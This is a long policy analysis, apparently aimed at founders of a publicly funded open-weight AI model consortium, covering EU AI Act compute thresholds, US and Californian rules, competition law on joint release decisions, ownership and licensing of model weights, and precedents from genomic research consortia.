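These rules therefore do not require safety testing for an open model without systemic risk. EUROPA's published competition rules contain only one safety condition, compliance with the AI Act. That condition could require extensive testing or none, depending on how the Commission classifies the model.

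### Calculating whether a model crosses the threshold

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the individual additions and multiplications that a computer performs. A common estimate is

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

where *C* is the number of operations, *P* the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and *D* the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process a token and four more to work out how to adjust the weights.

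Many large models are sparse, meaning they use only some of their parameters to process each token. A sparse model with 400 billion parameters might use 40 billion for each token, and engineers call these its active parameters.

| Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Presumed to have systemic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | No |
| 40 billion | 36 trillion | 8.6 × 10²⁴ | No, but close |
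| 120 billion | 15 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

A 400-billion-parameter model can therefore fall on either side of the threshold. A dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, will cross it after training on about 4.2 trillion tokens, while a sparse model that uses a tenth of them can train on almost 42 trillion. The Commission's version of the formula uses total parameters, but the guidelines give it only for some dense models. Their general method is to count the operations in each pass through the model, so active parameters seem the right figure for a sparse one. A consortium near the threshold should ask the Commission to confirm this before training.

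The 36-trillion-token example is realistic, since the guidelines mention two much smaller models trained on that many tokens. The guidelines also allow a 30% error in the estimate, so an estimate of 8.6 × 10²⁴ could be acceptable even if the true figure were 1.1 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold.

Computing that a developer uses to make training data can matter too. Suppose 2 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens in the first example came from another model with 200 billion active parameters, and the consortium kept only a tenth of what that model wrote. Writing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so the 20 trillion tokens took

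2 × (200 × 10⁹) × (20 × 10¹²) = 8 × 10²⁴ operations

Adding this to the original 3.6 × 10²⁴ gives 1.16 × 10²⁵, so the model exceeds the threshold. The Commission includes the discarded text because the developer needed it to select the rest. It doesn't count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, so a fully open project might stay below the threshold by publishing its data, while a developer that kept the same data private would exceed it.

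Training computation is only a rough guide to danger. A developer can train a small model on the answers of a much stronger one without counting the computation used to train the stronger one. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold of 10²⁵ operations if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, but it has to notice the model first. A consortium might also choose 100 billion active parameters instead of 120 billion to avoid the testing duties. The minimum safety requirements in its founding contract should therefore also apply to models below the threshold.

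The threshold does provide an early warning, because a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross it, and the guidelines expect providers to make an estimate before the main training run. The provider can argue that its model is well behind the most advanced ones, but it must supply the evidence, and the extra duties apply until the Commission agrees. Safeguards don't count as evidence, because a model with good safeguards still has the capabilities that create the risk. EUROPA might find it awkward to argue that its model is well behind, because it won its computing time by promising a frontier model.

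### The Code of Practice and open weights

Providers can show that they meet their legal duties by following the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow it has to explain how its own methods meet those duties and may receive more questions from the regulator. The code's safety chapter applies to models with systemic risk (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

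Under this chapter, a provider writes a framework that sets out which risks it will examine, who is responsible for them and how much risk it will accept. It must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before the model reaches the market. It then tests the model, estimates the likelihood and severity of possible harms, and goes ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. Before release, it must send a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

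Many of the code's safety measures work only while the provider controls the model and can filter its answers, widen access in phases or withdraw it from the market. A consortium can therefore rely on these measures only until it publishes the weights. The code's security duties for the weights also end at public release, because the weights are then no longer secret.

For open weights, the decision on acceptable risk matters most. The code requires a safety margin for the possibility that people will get around safeguards. A consortium should assume that someone will remove them completely and judge whether the model would still be acceptable. After release, it can still monitor code repositories and social media, and it must report serious incidents, within two days if they affect critical infrastructure. Monitoring and reporting can help others defend themselves.

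A provider whose model has no systemic risk can also sign the safety chapter. This would be an easy way for a smaller consortium to adopt an existing standard, but the AI Act still would not require it to carry out the tests, so the grant or the membership contract would have to require them.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. A week earlier, the EU had amended the Act through the AI Omnibus. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the Omnibus delayed most duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, until December 2027 or August 2028. The National Law Review confirms that the duties for general-purpose models kept their original timetable.

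The Omnibus also widened the AI Office's powers. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the office is now solely responsible for supervising an AI system when the same or related providers make both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. If Domyn built a chatbot on EUROPA's model, the AI Office would supervise both. National authorities would usually still supervise a product made by an unrelated hospital group, so a consortium with members in seven countries might need to deal with several regulators.

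The AI Office can demand documents, test a model, order a provider to reduce a risk, and recall a model. A recall is nearly useless once the weights are published. Evaluating the model during training could be much more useful, but the evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), and they also have to monitor the largest American companies.

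Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions. The office has also opened a whistleblower channel. This could help in a consortium because engineers from several members may see the same worrying test result, and one of them may be willing to report it.

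*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. It also describes an open letter from civil-society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament. The signatories complain that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to check claims about computing and test results. EuroHPC's supercomputer centres could check the computing claims for publicly funded models, since they already log each project's computing use.

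### American rules

US federal law has no equivalent of the AI Act's testing duties. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine top models for up to 30 days before release. For an open-weight model, this examination may be the government's last useful chance to find a problem, so an American consortium should make it compulsory in its own contract. The consortium may have trouble preparing, because officials would not disclose how the framework works, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, a November report by The Information.

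The executive order disclaims any licensing requirement, but the Commerce Department took export-control action against Anthropic in the same month. The Lawfare analysis of that episode argues that the two amount to a licensing system in practice. American export rules generally don't apply to software that is already public, so the department would have to act against an open-weight model before its publication. The department might also restrict a consortium from sending unreleased weights to partners abroad, or from showing controlled technology to foreign staff in the United States. An international consortium should get legal advice on these rules before deciding where to train.

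California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold, and has no exemption for open weights. A 400-billion-parameter dense model trained on 15 trillion tokens would fall well below California's threshold and would need about 42 trillion tokens to reach it.

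California's SB 53 requires developers above its threshold to publish basic information about a new model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and California can fine them up to $1 million for breaking it. A non-profit consortium would probably be exempt from the planning requirement because of its low revenue, unless a large member counted as its affiliate. The law does not let California approve or block a release.

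Congress may go further. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026, compares three proposals that would let the federal government block dangerous models: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. All three would set up federal evaluations and a regulator in the Commerce Department. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which would suit open weights well. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm third parties. An open-weight consortium would need to know whether that liability covered copies that other people had altered. None of these proposals would override stronger state laws.

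### Why an agreement not to release could break competition law

A company can normally keep its own weights private without giving a reason, but competitors that agree to withhold a product face more legal risk. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union both prohibit agreements that unreasonably restrict competition, and withholding products can raise prices and reduce choice.

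Suppose three consortium members sell access to their own chatbots and vote to withhold a free model that would have taken some of their customers. Even if they sincerely believed the model was dangerous, a start-up that had planned to build on it could argue that the members were protecting their sales, and a court would want to see the evidence behind the vote.

Governments have challenged research cooperation between rivals on similar grounds. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the major American carmakers of using a joint programme on exhaust controls to delay the technology, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the agreement.

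Both cases concerned agreements that allegedly made products worse for the public, so they don't show that a strict safety rule is illegal. But good intentions are not a complete defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's ban on its members bidding on price. The association argued that cheap engineering would be unsafe, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. A consortium would have a stronger defence if it could point to a specific risk in a specific model.

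### What the research exemptions protect

The US National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which Congress first passed in 1984 and later extended, gives joint research ventures two protections under antitrust law. Courts must weigh a venture's benefits against its harm to competition instead of condemning it automatically. If the venture notifies the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of signing its agreement, a successful private claimant can recover only its actual losses instead of the usual three times that amount.

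The act protects joint research and licences for its results. It doesn't generally protect agreements that restrict products developed outside the venture. A rule for the consortium's own weights is therefore much easier to defend than a promise by members to delay their separate models, though the rule could still be challenged.

The EU's research and development exemption, renewed in 2023, applies automatically to agreements that meet its conditions. Competing members can have a combined market share of no more than 25% when they sign. The agreement can't fix prices, and it generally can't limit output or stop members from doing similar research on their own after the project ends.

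The exemption also normally requires that all members have full access to the final results, both for further research and for commercial use. Publishing the weights would satisfy this condition, but a safety rule that withheld them might not, especially if some members could use the model only through a monitored service. An agreement outside the exemption can still be legal, but its members would have to show that it brought benefits that consumers shared, went no further than necessary and left enough competition in place.

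### Drafting a joint release rule

The safest rule covers only the jointly trained weights and any models that members derive from them before release. It leaves members free to train and publish other models whenever they like. A clause along these lines would draw that boundary:

> No member may publish or pass on weights trained under this agreement, or models derived from them, until the safety board approves their release. This does not restrict any model that a member develops without those weights.

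The contract should tie the board's decision to named dangers and published test criteria. It should bar the board from considering a release's effect on members' sales, and bar employees of a competing member from voting on the release. The board can receive test results without members exchanging their prices, customer lists or launch plans. These precautions also protect the safety decision, since a board member who worries about a rival product may be too strict one year and too lenient the next.

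A refusal to release a model's weights should last no longer than the risk requires. The board could record its reasons and review them every six months, or sooner if a comparable model appeared elsewhere and reduced the marginal risk of release. The consortium could also give outsiders the same monitored access to a withheld model as members, so that a refusal would not give members an advantage over companies that had expected to download the weights.

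The rule is also easier to defend if a public funder writes it into the grant before the members join, because it then looks less like a bargain between rivals. The founders can reduce the remaining uncertainty by asking the competition authorities in advance. The Justice Department reviews proposed business conduct on request, and the European Commission can give informal guidance on new legal questions. Either process may take months, so the founders should send the draft rule before they start training.

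## Ownership, patents and licences

A member that publishes the consortium's weights without permission breaks its contract. If it also owns part of those weights, it can argue that it was only using its own property, and a court may have to settle the dispute while people are downloading them. The founders should therefore decide who will own the weights before training starts.

Research contracts usually separate what members bring from what they make together. Imec's *FAQ about Intellectual Property Rights (IPR)*, a guide from a Belgian chip research centre, calls the knowledge that exists when a project starts "background" and everything the partners develop in carrying it out "foreground". Knowledge that a partner develops at the same time but outside the project is "sideground".

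In a model consortium, background might include a publisher's archive, a company's training software or an older model that the engineers build on. The foreground would be the finished weights, the partly trained versions, the training records and the safety test results. A chatbot that one member trains separately on its own machines would be sideground, and the consortium would have no claim on it.

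Background can also delay a release. Suppose a company lends the project its text archive under a licence that ends when the company leaves. It could quit just before publication and claim that the others no longer had the right to distribute a model trained on that text. The electronics consortium iNEMI has a rule that would prevent this. Under its *IP Policy*, participants declare which of their existing patents and copyrights they will share, and give one another irrevocable, royalty-free licences to them. A model consortium should ask for irrevocable rights to anything used in training.

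*Data ownership in genomic research consortia*, a survey of these projects' governing documents, found that 26 consortia explicitly referred to intellectual property, while others did not mention it.

### How ownership affects the release decision

| Who owns the finished weights | Who can publish them | Who can stop publication |
|---|---|---|
| One body | That body | That body |
| All members, and each may use them freely | Any member | Nobody |
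| All members, and each use needs everyone's consent | All members together | Any member |
| Nobody | Anyone with a copy | Nobody |

ELSIhub's *Patenting and Licensing in Genomics* (2025) explains that if two owners hold different patents covering one invention, neither can use it until they agree. The default rules for joint ownership vary by country. An American co-owner of a patent can generally use the invention without asking the others, while German co-authors generally need one another's consent to publish their work. An international consortium that did not agree on its own rules might not know which members had a veto.

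Suppose five members own the weights of a dangerous model and any of them may publish it alone. If each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking it safe, the chance that at least one publishes it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. With twenty members, it is 88%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, because the most mistaken member determines the outcome.

Requiring everyone's consent creates the opposite problem. If each member has a 10% chance of refusing a harmless model, at least one will block it 41% of the time with five members and 88% with twenty. Mistakenly withholding a model does less harm than mistakenly releasing one, but a publicly funded open-weight project that almost never published would be hard to justify. In practice the members would see the same test results, so their mistakes would overlap and both sets of figures would be lower.

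If the weights have a single owner, whether they are published no longer depends on the most reckless or the most timid member. The owner can also ask a court to stop a member that threatens to publish them, without first persuading the other members to sue. But the owner could publish the weights by itself, so its charter should require the safety board's approval before it does.

### Shared rights at SEMATECH and Imec

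Patent ownership at SEMATECH depended on who employed the inventor. *Sematech's burgeoning patents may be future revenue generator* (Dunn, 1997) describes a portfolio of about 70 patents. If a member's engineer invented something while on loan to SEMATECH, the member generally owned the patent and could license it to outsiders, and every other member got a royalty-free licence. SEMATECH owned what its own employees invented, and its board could license those patents to non-members, though it had not yet done so.

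These rules were meant to prevent anyone from stopping members using technology they had paid for. They seem to have worked, since SEMATECH's general counsel told Dunn that the consortium had used its patents only defensively.

Members also had exclusive use of new equipment for a period, because toolmakers that developed a machine with SEMATECH's money had to supply members before selling it to anyone else. This gave companies a reason to pay their dues, but it worked against SEMATECH's later effort to keep American toolmakers in business. Members had about 80% of American chipmaking capacity, according to GAO, so during that period toolmakers could not sell to the companies with the other fifth or to any foreign buyer. Taxpayers were also helping to pay for machines that smaller American chipmakers could not yet buy. SEMATECH relaxed the rule in 1991.

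Ownership by inventor would not work for weights. A patent names its inventors, but nobody can tell which member's engineers produced which of a model's billions of weights. All the members would therefore probably own the weights jointly.

The Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding SEMATECH* also let the department, as public funder, use intellectual property, trade secrets and technical data that the consortium owned and had developed. An AI funder may well ask for similar rights. It should then have to follow the same security rules as the members, and it should need the safety board's approval to publish the weights or pass them to another ministry.

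Imec, which the Flemish government founded in 1984, signs a separate contract with each company in a research programme. Leten, Vanhaverbeke and colleagues (2013) describe the terms in *IP Models to Orchestrate Innovation Ecosystems*. A company pays an entrance fee and yearly fees for a non-exclusive licence to the results it needs, and it cannot transfer the licence to anyone outside the programme. Imec alone owns what its own researchers invent. If a company's engineers contribute, Imec and the company normally own the result together, and each can use it as it likes. A company can also pay for private research alongside the programme and keep the results to itself.

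Ryckaert and Van den Broeck (2008) explain in *IMEC Industrial Affiliation Program (IIAP) as IPR model* that the policy aims to prevent partners from blocking one another. It also lets Imec use the results of one programme as background for the next. Companies have accepted these terms. Leten and colleagues count 587 that had joined at least one programme since the early 1990s, and public grants fell from more than 90% of Imec's revenue at its foundation to 15% in 2011. The study has no comparison group, and two of its five authors worked for Imec, so the ownership rules may account for only part of this success.

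Imec prefers to own joint inventions outright and give its partner a broad licence, because this gives it more control and less paperwork. It tries to negotiate these terms but often settles for joint ownership. That compromise is reasonable for a patented manufacturing step, since a partner can use the step without destroying anything. But a co-owner free to use model weights as it liked could publish them online, so a model consortium should insist on sole ownership.

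Imec's neutrality is also worth copying. Because Imec sells no chips, companies can discuss their plans with it without helping a competitor. A foundation, university or supercomputing centre could similarly serve as the neutral owner of a model's weights. If the company leading the project owned them instead, the other members would have good reason to suspect that its commercial plans influenced each release.

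The US National Institutes of Health once used ownership in much the same way. After the Second World War, it encouraged its researchers to patent their discoveries but kept ownership of the patents, so that it could license several companies and prevent monopolies (Sturdy, 2025, *The commercial roots of the genomic commons*). Drug companies wanted exclusive rights and largely refused to use these patents. By the early 1970s the agency was letting universities with suitable policies own and manage them, and in 1980 the Bayh-Dole Act gave universities broad freedom to patent federally funded discoveries. An American university in a consortium may therefore own its inventions unless it agrees to transfer them.

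### Patents that keep results free, and a ban on patents

By the late 1990s some companies in the same industry had come to favour results that nobody owned. Drug companies wanted a map of single nucleotide polymorphisms (SNPs), places where one letter of DNA differs between people, because these differences might help explain why a medicine works for some patients and not others. In 1997 Abbott Laboratories announced that it would invest up to $45 million in a biotechnology company that planned to build private SNP databases and patent promising entries. Sturdy argues that large drug companies supported a public map mainly to stop smaller biotechnology firms from gaining power over them.

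Thirteen drug and technology companies joined public and charitable funders in the SNP Consortium. Michael Morgan of the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity that helped fund it, describes its rules in *New Paradigms in Industry* (Morgan, 2003). The consortium filed patent applications on batches of SNPs only to establish a date, so that nobody else could patent them later and sell them back to the members. It then released the data to members and everyone else at the same time, about every three months, without charging for access or licences.

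GlaxoSmithKline had estimated that a map of 150,000 SNPs would cost it about $250 million, or roughly $1,700 per SNP. The consortium mapped at least 1.25 million on a budget of $44 million, or about $35 per SNP. Sequencing was getting cheaper and the public Human Genome Project was providing much of the groundwork, so the patent rule explains at most part of the saving. Competitors' response is better evidence that the rule achieved its purpose. Sturdy reports that by 2005 even the most confident commercial rivals had conceded that they might as well make their own SNPs public.

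According to *Genomics in the public domain*, the companies also hoped that regulators would more readily approve genetic tests based on public markers, because other scientists could check and challenge them. An AI consortium has a similar reason to publish most of its safety tests, although it should keep some questions private so that developers can't train a model to recognise them.

The Structural Genomics Consortium (SGC), which began in 2003, went further and banned patents on its work. It studies the shapes of human proteins and makes chemical probes, small molecules that block a particular protein so researchers can find out what it does. It puts its findings and probes in the public domain to avoid negotiations over rights and let many laboratories work on the same protein at once. *Embedding a commitment to equitable global access* notes that advocates also argue that few university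 patent offices earn enough to cover their costs.

Lee (2015), in *Open Access Target Validation Is a More Efficient Way*, gives the example of a probe called JQ1. The SGC and its collaborators took 11 months to design it and test it on cells from patients with a rare, incurable cancer. Within half a year of the release of JQ1 and similar probes from GlaxoSmithKline and Pfizer, other scientists had linked the protein family these probes target to leukaemia, septic shock and HIV infection. Companies had registered twelve clinical trials of related drugs by early 2015, and nine of the first ten came from small firms. The SGC had also produced 1,195 protein structures by 2013, according to a RAND Europe evaluation summarised in *Reflections on the Future of Pharmaceutical Public-Private Partnerships*.

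Lee works for the SGC, and nobody can know how quickly the same drugs would have appeared with patents. But the small firms' trials support the competition argument for open models, because those firms could start work without anyone's permission.

An AI consortium should copy the SGC's patent ban for its safety tools. If one member patented a good method of detecting stolen weights, the others might go without it. The consortium can prevent outsiders from patenting such a tool by publishing a dated description, much as the SNP Consortium did with its patent filings. It shouldn't patent dangerous discoveries, because patent offices normally publish applications after 18 months.

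Both genomic projects were designed to make withholding results difficult, so neither offers a way to hold back a finished result. The model weights need an owner until the safety board approves their release.

### Can anyone own a set of numbers?

It is uncertain whether copyright protects weights. Copyright covers original expression by a human author. Engineers choose a model's data and training settings, but a computer calculates the weights. A developer could argue that choosing the data is creative, just as choosing the pieces for an anthology is. A sceptic would reply that readers can see an editor's choices in the anthology, but nobody can find the engineers' choices in any particular weight.

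The cost of training a model does not by itself establish ownership of its weights. In 1991 the US Supreme Court held that the effort of compiling a telephone directory did not entitle it to copyright. European law separately protects investment in databases, but only in collections whose entries people can look up individually, and a model hardly fits that description.

A consortium can reduce this uncertainty with a broad contract. Imec's agreement for joint projects (2019) defines foreground as results "whether or not eligible for protection". Under a clause like this, a member that had agreed to leave the weights with one owner would still be bound even if copyright did not cover them. The owner can also protect unreleased weights as a trade secret if it takes reasonable steps to keep them confidential. A court could then act against someone outside the consortium who knowingly obtained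 a stolen copy. Publishing the weights ends that protection and leaves the consortium with only its licence.

### What a model licence can enforce

Permissive licences let people do almost anything with a model. Apache 2.0, one of the most common, allows anyone to use, change and sell the work as long as they keep the required notices. It also gives users a licence to the contributors' relevant patents. Linåker and colleagues report that OpenAI used it for the two open models it released in August 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model that year under the MIT licence, which is similarly permissive.

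BigScience released BLOOM in 2022 under a Responsible AI Licence, which let anyone download the model but prohibited a list of uses, such as harming children or predicting whether someone would commit a crime. People who shared an altered version had to pass on the same restrictions. BigCode, a project led by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, released its programming model StarCoder in 2023 under a similar licence, which prohibited uses such as making malware.

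These licences conflict with the usual meaning of open source. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the best-known definition, has ten criteria for software, listed in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). A licence can't discriminate against any person, group or field of endeavour, so even a ban on building weapons would disqualify it. The initiative's separate definition for AI also requires open-source licences for the weights and code, along with the training data or detailed information about it. Few developers meet the whole standard. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe the definition requires.

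The EU's AI Act is more flexible and allows narrow safety restrictions. A consortium that wants to be able to include them should promise "open weights" in its grant, because a promise of "open source" could be read as ruling out any restriction. EUROPA has less room to add restrictions because Domyn has already promised a fully open-source model.

A list of prohibited uses mainly affects people who read licences and try to comply with them. BLOOM's list included giving medical advice and interpreting medical results, so a hospital's lawyers might have refused to let doctors try the model. Someone planning a cyberattack already risks prison and is unlikely to worry about a claim for breach of licence. To bring that claim, the consortium would have to identify the attacker, find a court with jurisdiction and sue, probably after the harm was done.

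Companies are easier to influence because they have names, assets and customers. A firm selling surveillance software could lose a contract if its use of the model was plainly unlicensed. A licence also gives the consortium grounds to complain to a site that hosts a prohibited version. In the United States, a site that receives a valid copyright notice normally removes the file to keep its legal protection. If copyright doesn't cover the weights, the consortium has to rely on the site's rules or goodwill.

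The safety board should assess each model as if it had no licence. If the model is safe enough on that assumption, Apache 2.0 is probably the best choice, because small companies understand it and can combine the model with other software. A narrow restriction could still be worthwhile where the main danger comes from identifiable companies, but the board should never approve a release because of one.

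### What the consortium agreement should say

The agreement could assign rights in this way:

| Item | Owner | Use before release | Who decides on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| A member's existing data, software and models | The member | Project work, under an irrevocable licence | The member |
| The weights, including partly trained and derived versions | A neutral body that sells no AI products | Research and testing on controlled machines | The safety board |
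| Safety tools | Whoever made them, with no patents | Free for all members and outside testers | The project team, unless the board objects |
| Safety test results | The neutral body | Testers, the board and members that need them | The board |

Members should transfer any rights they may have in the weights when they join, before the model exists. If they only promised to transfer them later, a reluctant member could use the transfer to bargain. Each member also has to make sure its employees and contractors have signed over their rights, or an engineer on loan from a university could turn out to be a co-owner.

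Derived versions of a model need particular attention because Imec lets companies own the results of private research done alongside a programme. A hospital group might pay to adapt an unreleased model to its patients' records. The group could reasonably keep the records and the medical software to itself, but it should not own the adapted weights, because publishing them would also publish most of the original model.

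The neutral body could also go bankrupt. A liquidator normally has to raise money for creditors, and unreleased weights might be the most valuable thing left to sell. The agreement should transfer the weights to the public funder or another named public body before they can be sold, with the safety board's conditions attached. A lawyer would have to check this clause, because some countries do not let a contract move assets away from creditors once a company is insolvent.

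Safety tools should be free to everyone, including competitors, under a licence such as Apache 2.0, whose patent terms would prevent a member from contributing a filter and later demanding royalties from people who use it. Some test results should be shared less widely. A finding that a model refuses harmless medical questions can be published at once, but the exact method that got a model to explain how to make a toxin should go only to people who can fix the problem or defend against it. As a commercial precedent, one Imec programme let every partner learn how a class of insulating materials worked, but let only the owner of each material see how well it performed.

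### Should members get to use the model first?

Taxpayers could fairly object to any early use by members. If the public pays half the cost of a model, a start-up outside the consortium has helped pay for its competitors' head start. SEMATECH had this problem. Most of the ten non-member chipmakers GAO interviewed had received slight benefits at most, though five of their executives thought the consortium was doing at least a moderate amount to improve the industry's competitiveness.

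Companies joined the SNP Consortium without getting a head start on its results, although the usual argument is that they would free-ride. But its members got an unusually good bargain. Even a company that paid the whole $44 million alone would have spent less than a fifth of what GlaxoSmithKline estimated a smaller map would cost. An AI company that stays out of a consortium can download another open model, so it may need a further reason to join.

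A short period of early use is a reasonable concession if members won't join without it. It should carry the same limits as any other pre-release access, and small companies and independent safety researchers should be able to apply for it. Four of the executives who spoke to GAO said information about the research, or access to seminars, workshops and technical papers, would help them most, and a consortium can offer these at little cost.

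The members' head start also needs a fixed end, or they would gain from every delay and might ask for tests that served no safety purpose. Suppose it lasts three months. If the safety board hasn't approved the release by then, vetted outsiders get monitored access on the same terms as members, and the board can take another six months without extending the head start.

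## How public research consortia have decided what to release

Once a consortium has settled who owns its weights, it needs a rule for deciding when to publish them. Geneticists have written such rules for their data since the early 1990s, loosening some and tightening others. Virologists had much less guidance in 2011, when two teams submitted papers on bird flu that a US government board thought too dangerous to publish in full.

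### The Bermuda Principles

The Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003, was a publicly and charitably funded effort to read the complete sequence of human DNA. Its American funders at first gave laboratories six months to check new data and apply for patents before releasing it. In February 1996, about 50 scientists and officials met in Bermuda to plan the main phase of the work. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) describes how John Sulston and Robert Waterston, who had led the sequencing of a nematode worm, persuaded the meeting to adopt daily release. Worm researchers had shared unfinished results for years because it helped them catch mistakes and avoid duplicating work.

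Sequencing machines of the time read DNA in short fragments, which software joined into longer stretches. HUGO's *Summary of Principles Agreed at the First International Strategy Meeting* (1996) called for laboratories to release these stretches "as soon as possible" and to send finished sequence to the public databases immediately. It noted that some laboratories would make automatic daily releases of stretches longer than 1,000 letters. A firm deadline came from a funder in April 1997, when the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), part of the NIH, told its large-scale sequencing laboratories to release every stretch of at least 2,000 letters within 24 hours of producing it (NHGRI, 2003).

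The scientists in Bermuda had voted as individuals, and most had no authority to commit their governments. Their funders made the principles binding. The Wellcome Trust made daily release a condition of its grants in 1996, and the NIH's genome centre added a looser condition to its own grants that April. Together the Trust and the NIH paid for about 90% of the human sequencing, so a laboratory that refused had few other sources of funding. The funders had less power over patents, which the Bayh-Dole Act had left to the universities. The NIH could only discourage patents on raw sequence and watch for applications.

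The project also limited how much of the genome each laboratory could reserve for sequencing. From 1997, a laboratory could reserve only about three times as much as it had released the year before. One that withheld data would soon run out of new regions to sequence. An AI consortium could copy this rule by giving members computing time for the next model only after they had delivered their safety reports on the last one.

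Germany had a different policy, which let its laboratories keep data confidential for up to six months and then gave a group of eight companies three months of privileged access. In March 1997 two senior American officials wrote that, with these restrictions, Germany was "not, in fact, participating in the Human Genome Project". By the next Bermuda meeting, the German government had lifted the policy for its sequencing laboratories. Japan received a similar letter in 1998 and complied without ever adopting a written rule. The threat of exclusion worked because German and Japanese scientists badly wanted to take part.

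The geneticist Maynard Olson boycotted the 1996 meeting. He did not want to patent sequences, but he thought a laboratory needed more than a day to check that its machines were working properly. Craig Venter and Mark Adams, who ran a non-profit sequencing institute, argued in *Science* for caution about releasing unreviewed results and said that daily release didn't suit every laboratory. Some centres were still releasing data only every three months in 1997, which supported their argument about daily release. Sulston's side replied that laboratories would label unfinished data as unfinished and publish a corrected version later. This was a good answer for DNA sequences, because nobody has a reason to prefer the version with the mistakes.

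Venter later led Celera, a company that raced the public project and sold access to its own sequence. In 2013 the economist Heidi Williams compared genes that the public project had sequenced first with genes that Celera had restricted. Maxson Jones and colleagues report that the public genes had 20–30% more scientific citations and a similar advantage in diagnostic test development. This is good evidence for openness, but it is little help in judging the 24-hour deadline, because Williams compared free data with restricted data, not daily release with monthly release.

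### Fort Lauderdale and the HapMap licence

Daily release meant an outsider could download a laboratory's data and publish the first analysis of it. In December 2000 NHGRI extended its rule to the raw data from a newer sequencing method, but let laboratories attach a notice allowing anyone to use the data for any purpose except publishing a large-scale analysis before the laboratory did. By 2002 scientists were arguing over whether public data should carry any such limit, and the Wellcome Trust invited about 40 people to Fort Lauderdale, Florida, in January 2003 to settle the question.

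The Wellcome Trust's *Sharing Data from Large-scale Biological Research Projects* (2003) reaffirmed the Bermuda Principles and extended them to all sequence data. It also recommended rapid release for other "community resource projects", which exist mainly to produce something for other scientists to use. Under its proposals, funders would require release and pay for the databases. Producers would announce their plans in advance and release the data without restrictions, while users would cite the producers and respect their wish to publish first. NHGRI then proposed to drop its restriction and rely on users' courtesy, backed by journals and peer reviewers.

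The participants also allowed time for quality checks. NHGRI's revised policy kept the 24-hour deadline for ordinary stretches of sequence, but let laboratories using the newer method hold an assembled genome until it met quality criteria. This partly answered Olson's objection.

The report accepts that some people will misuse the data and calls this "a necessary risk". But the misuse in question is a breach of scientific etiquette, which might deprive a researcher of credit for a paper. A consortium shouldn't apply that reasoning to model weights, because their misuse could injure people who never agreed to take the risk.

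The International HapMap Project, a $130 million effort to map common patterns of human genetic variation, published most of its results freely from its launch in 2002. But to see the DNA readings from individual volunteers, users had to click to accept a licence. They promised not to stop anyone else from using the data, and to share it only with people who had accepted the same terms. The consortium feared that a company might combine the readings with its own data, patent the result and shut out other researchers.

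The licence kept the HapMap readings out of major public databases, which accepted only data without conditions. On 10 December 2004 the consortium dropped the licence. By then it had released data on about a million points of variation, and the company Perlegen had released data on 1.6 million more. NHGRI's *International HapMap Consortium Widens Data Access* (2004) explains that, with so much data public, the consortium now considered the patterns too obvious to patent. The licence had been temporary from the start, according to the Sanger Institute's *International HapMap Consortium Releases All Data to the Public* (2004).

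HapMap's restriction was good because it had a stated purpose, covered only the data that needed it, and ended once that purpose no longer applied. Imposing the restriction at the start also mattered, because the consortium could remove a condition in a day but could not have imposed one on people who had already downloaded the data without it.

### The withdrawal of pooled genetic data in 2008

Many genetic studies compare people who have a disease with people who don't. The NIH used to publish the pooled results from these studies, such as how common each DNA variant was among the patients, while restricting access to individual records. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, showed that participants could be identified from pooled results, although geneticists had assumed that pooling hid them.

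Their method requires a detailed DNA profile of the person from some other source. At each place where people's DNA varies, let *Y* be the share of the person's two copies that have a particular letter (0, ½ or 1). Let *M* be that letter's share in the study group, and *P* its share in the general population. The method calculates

*D* = |*Y* − *P*| − |*Y* − *M*|

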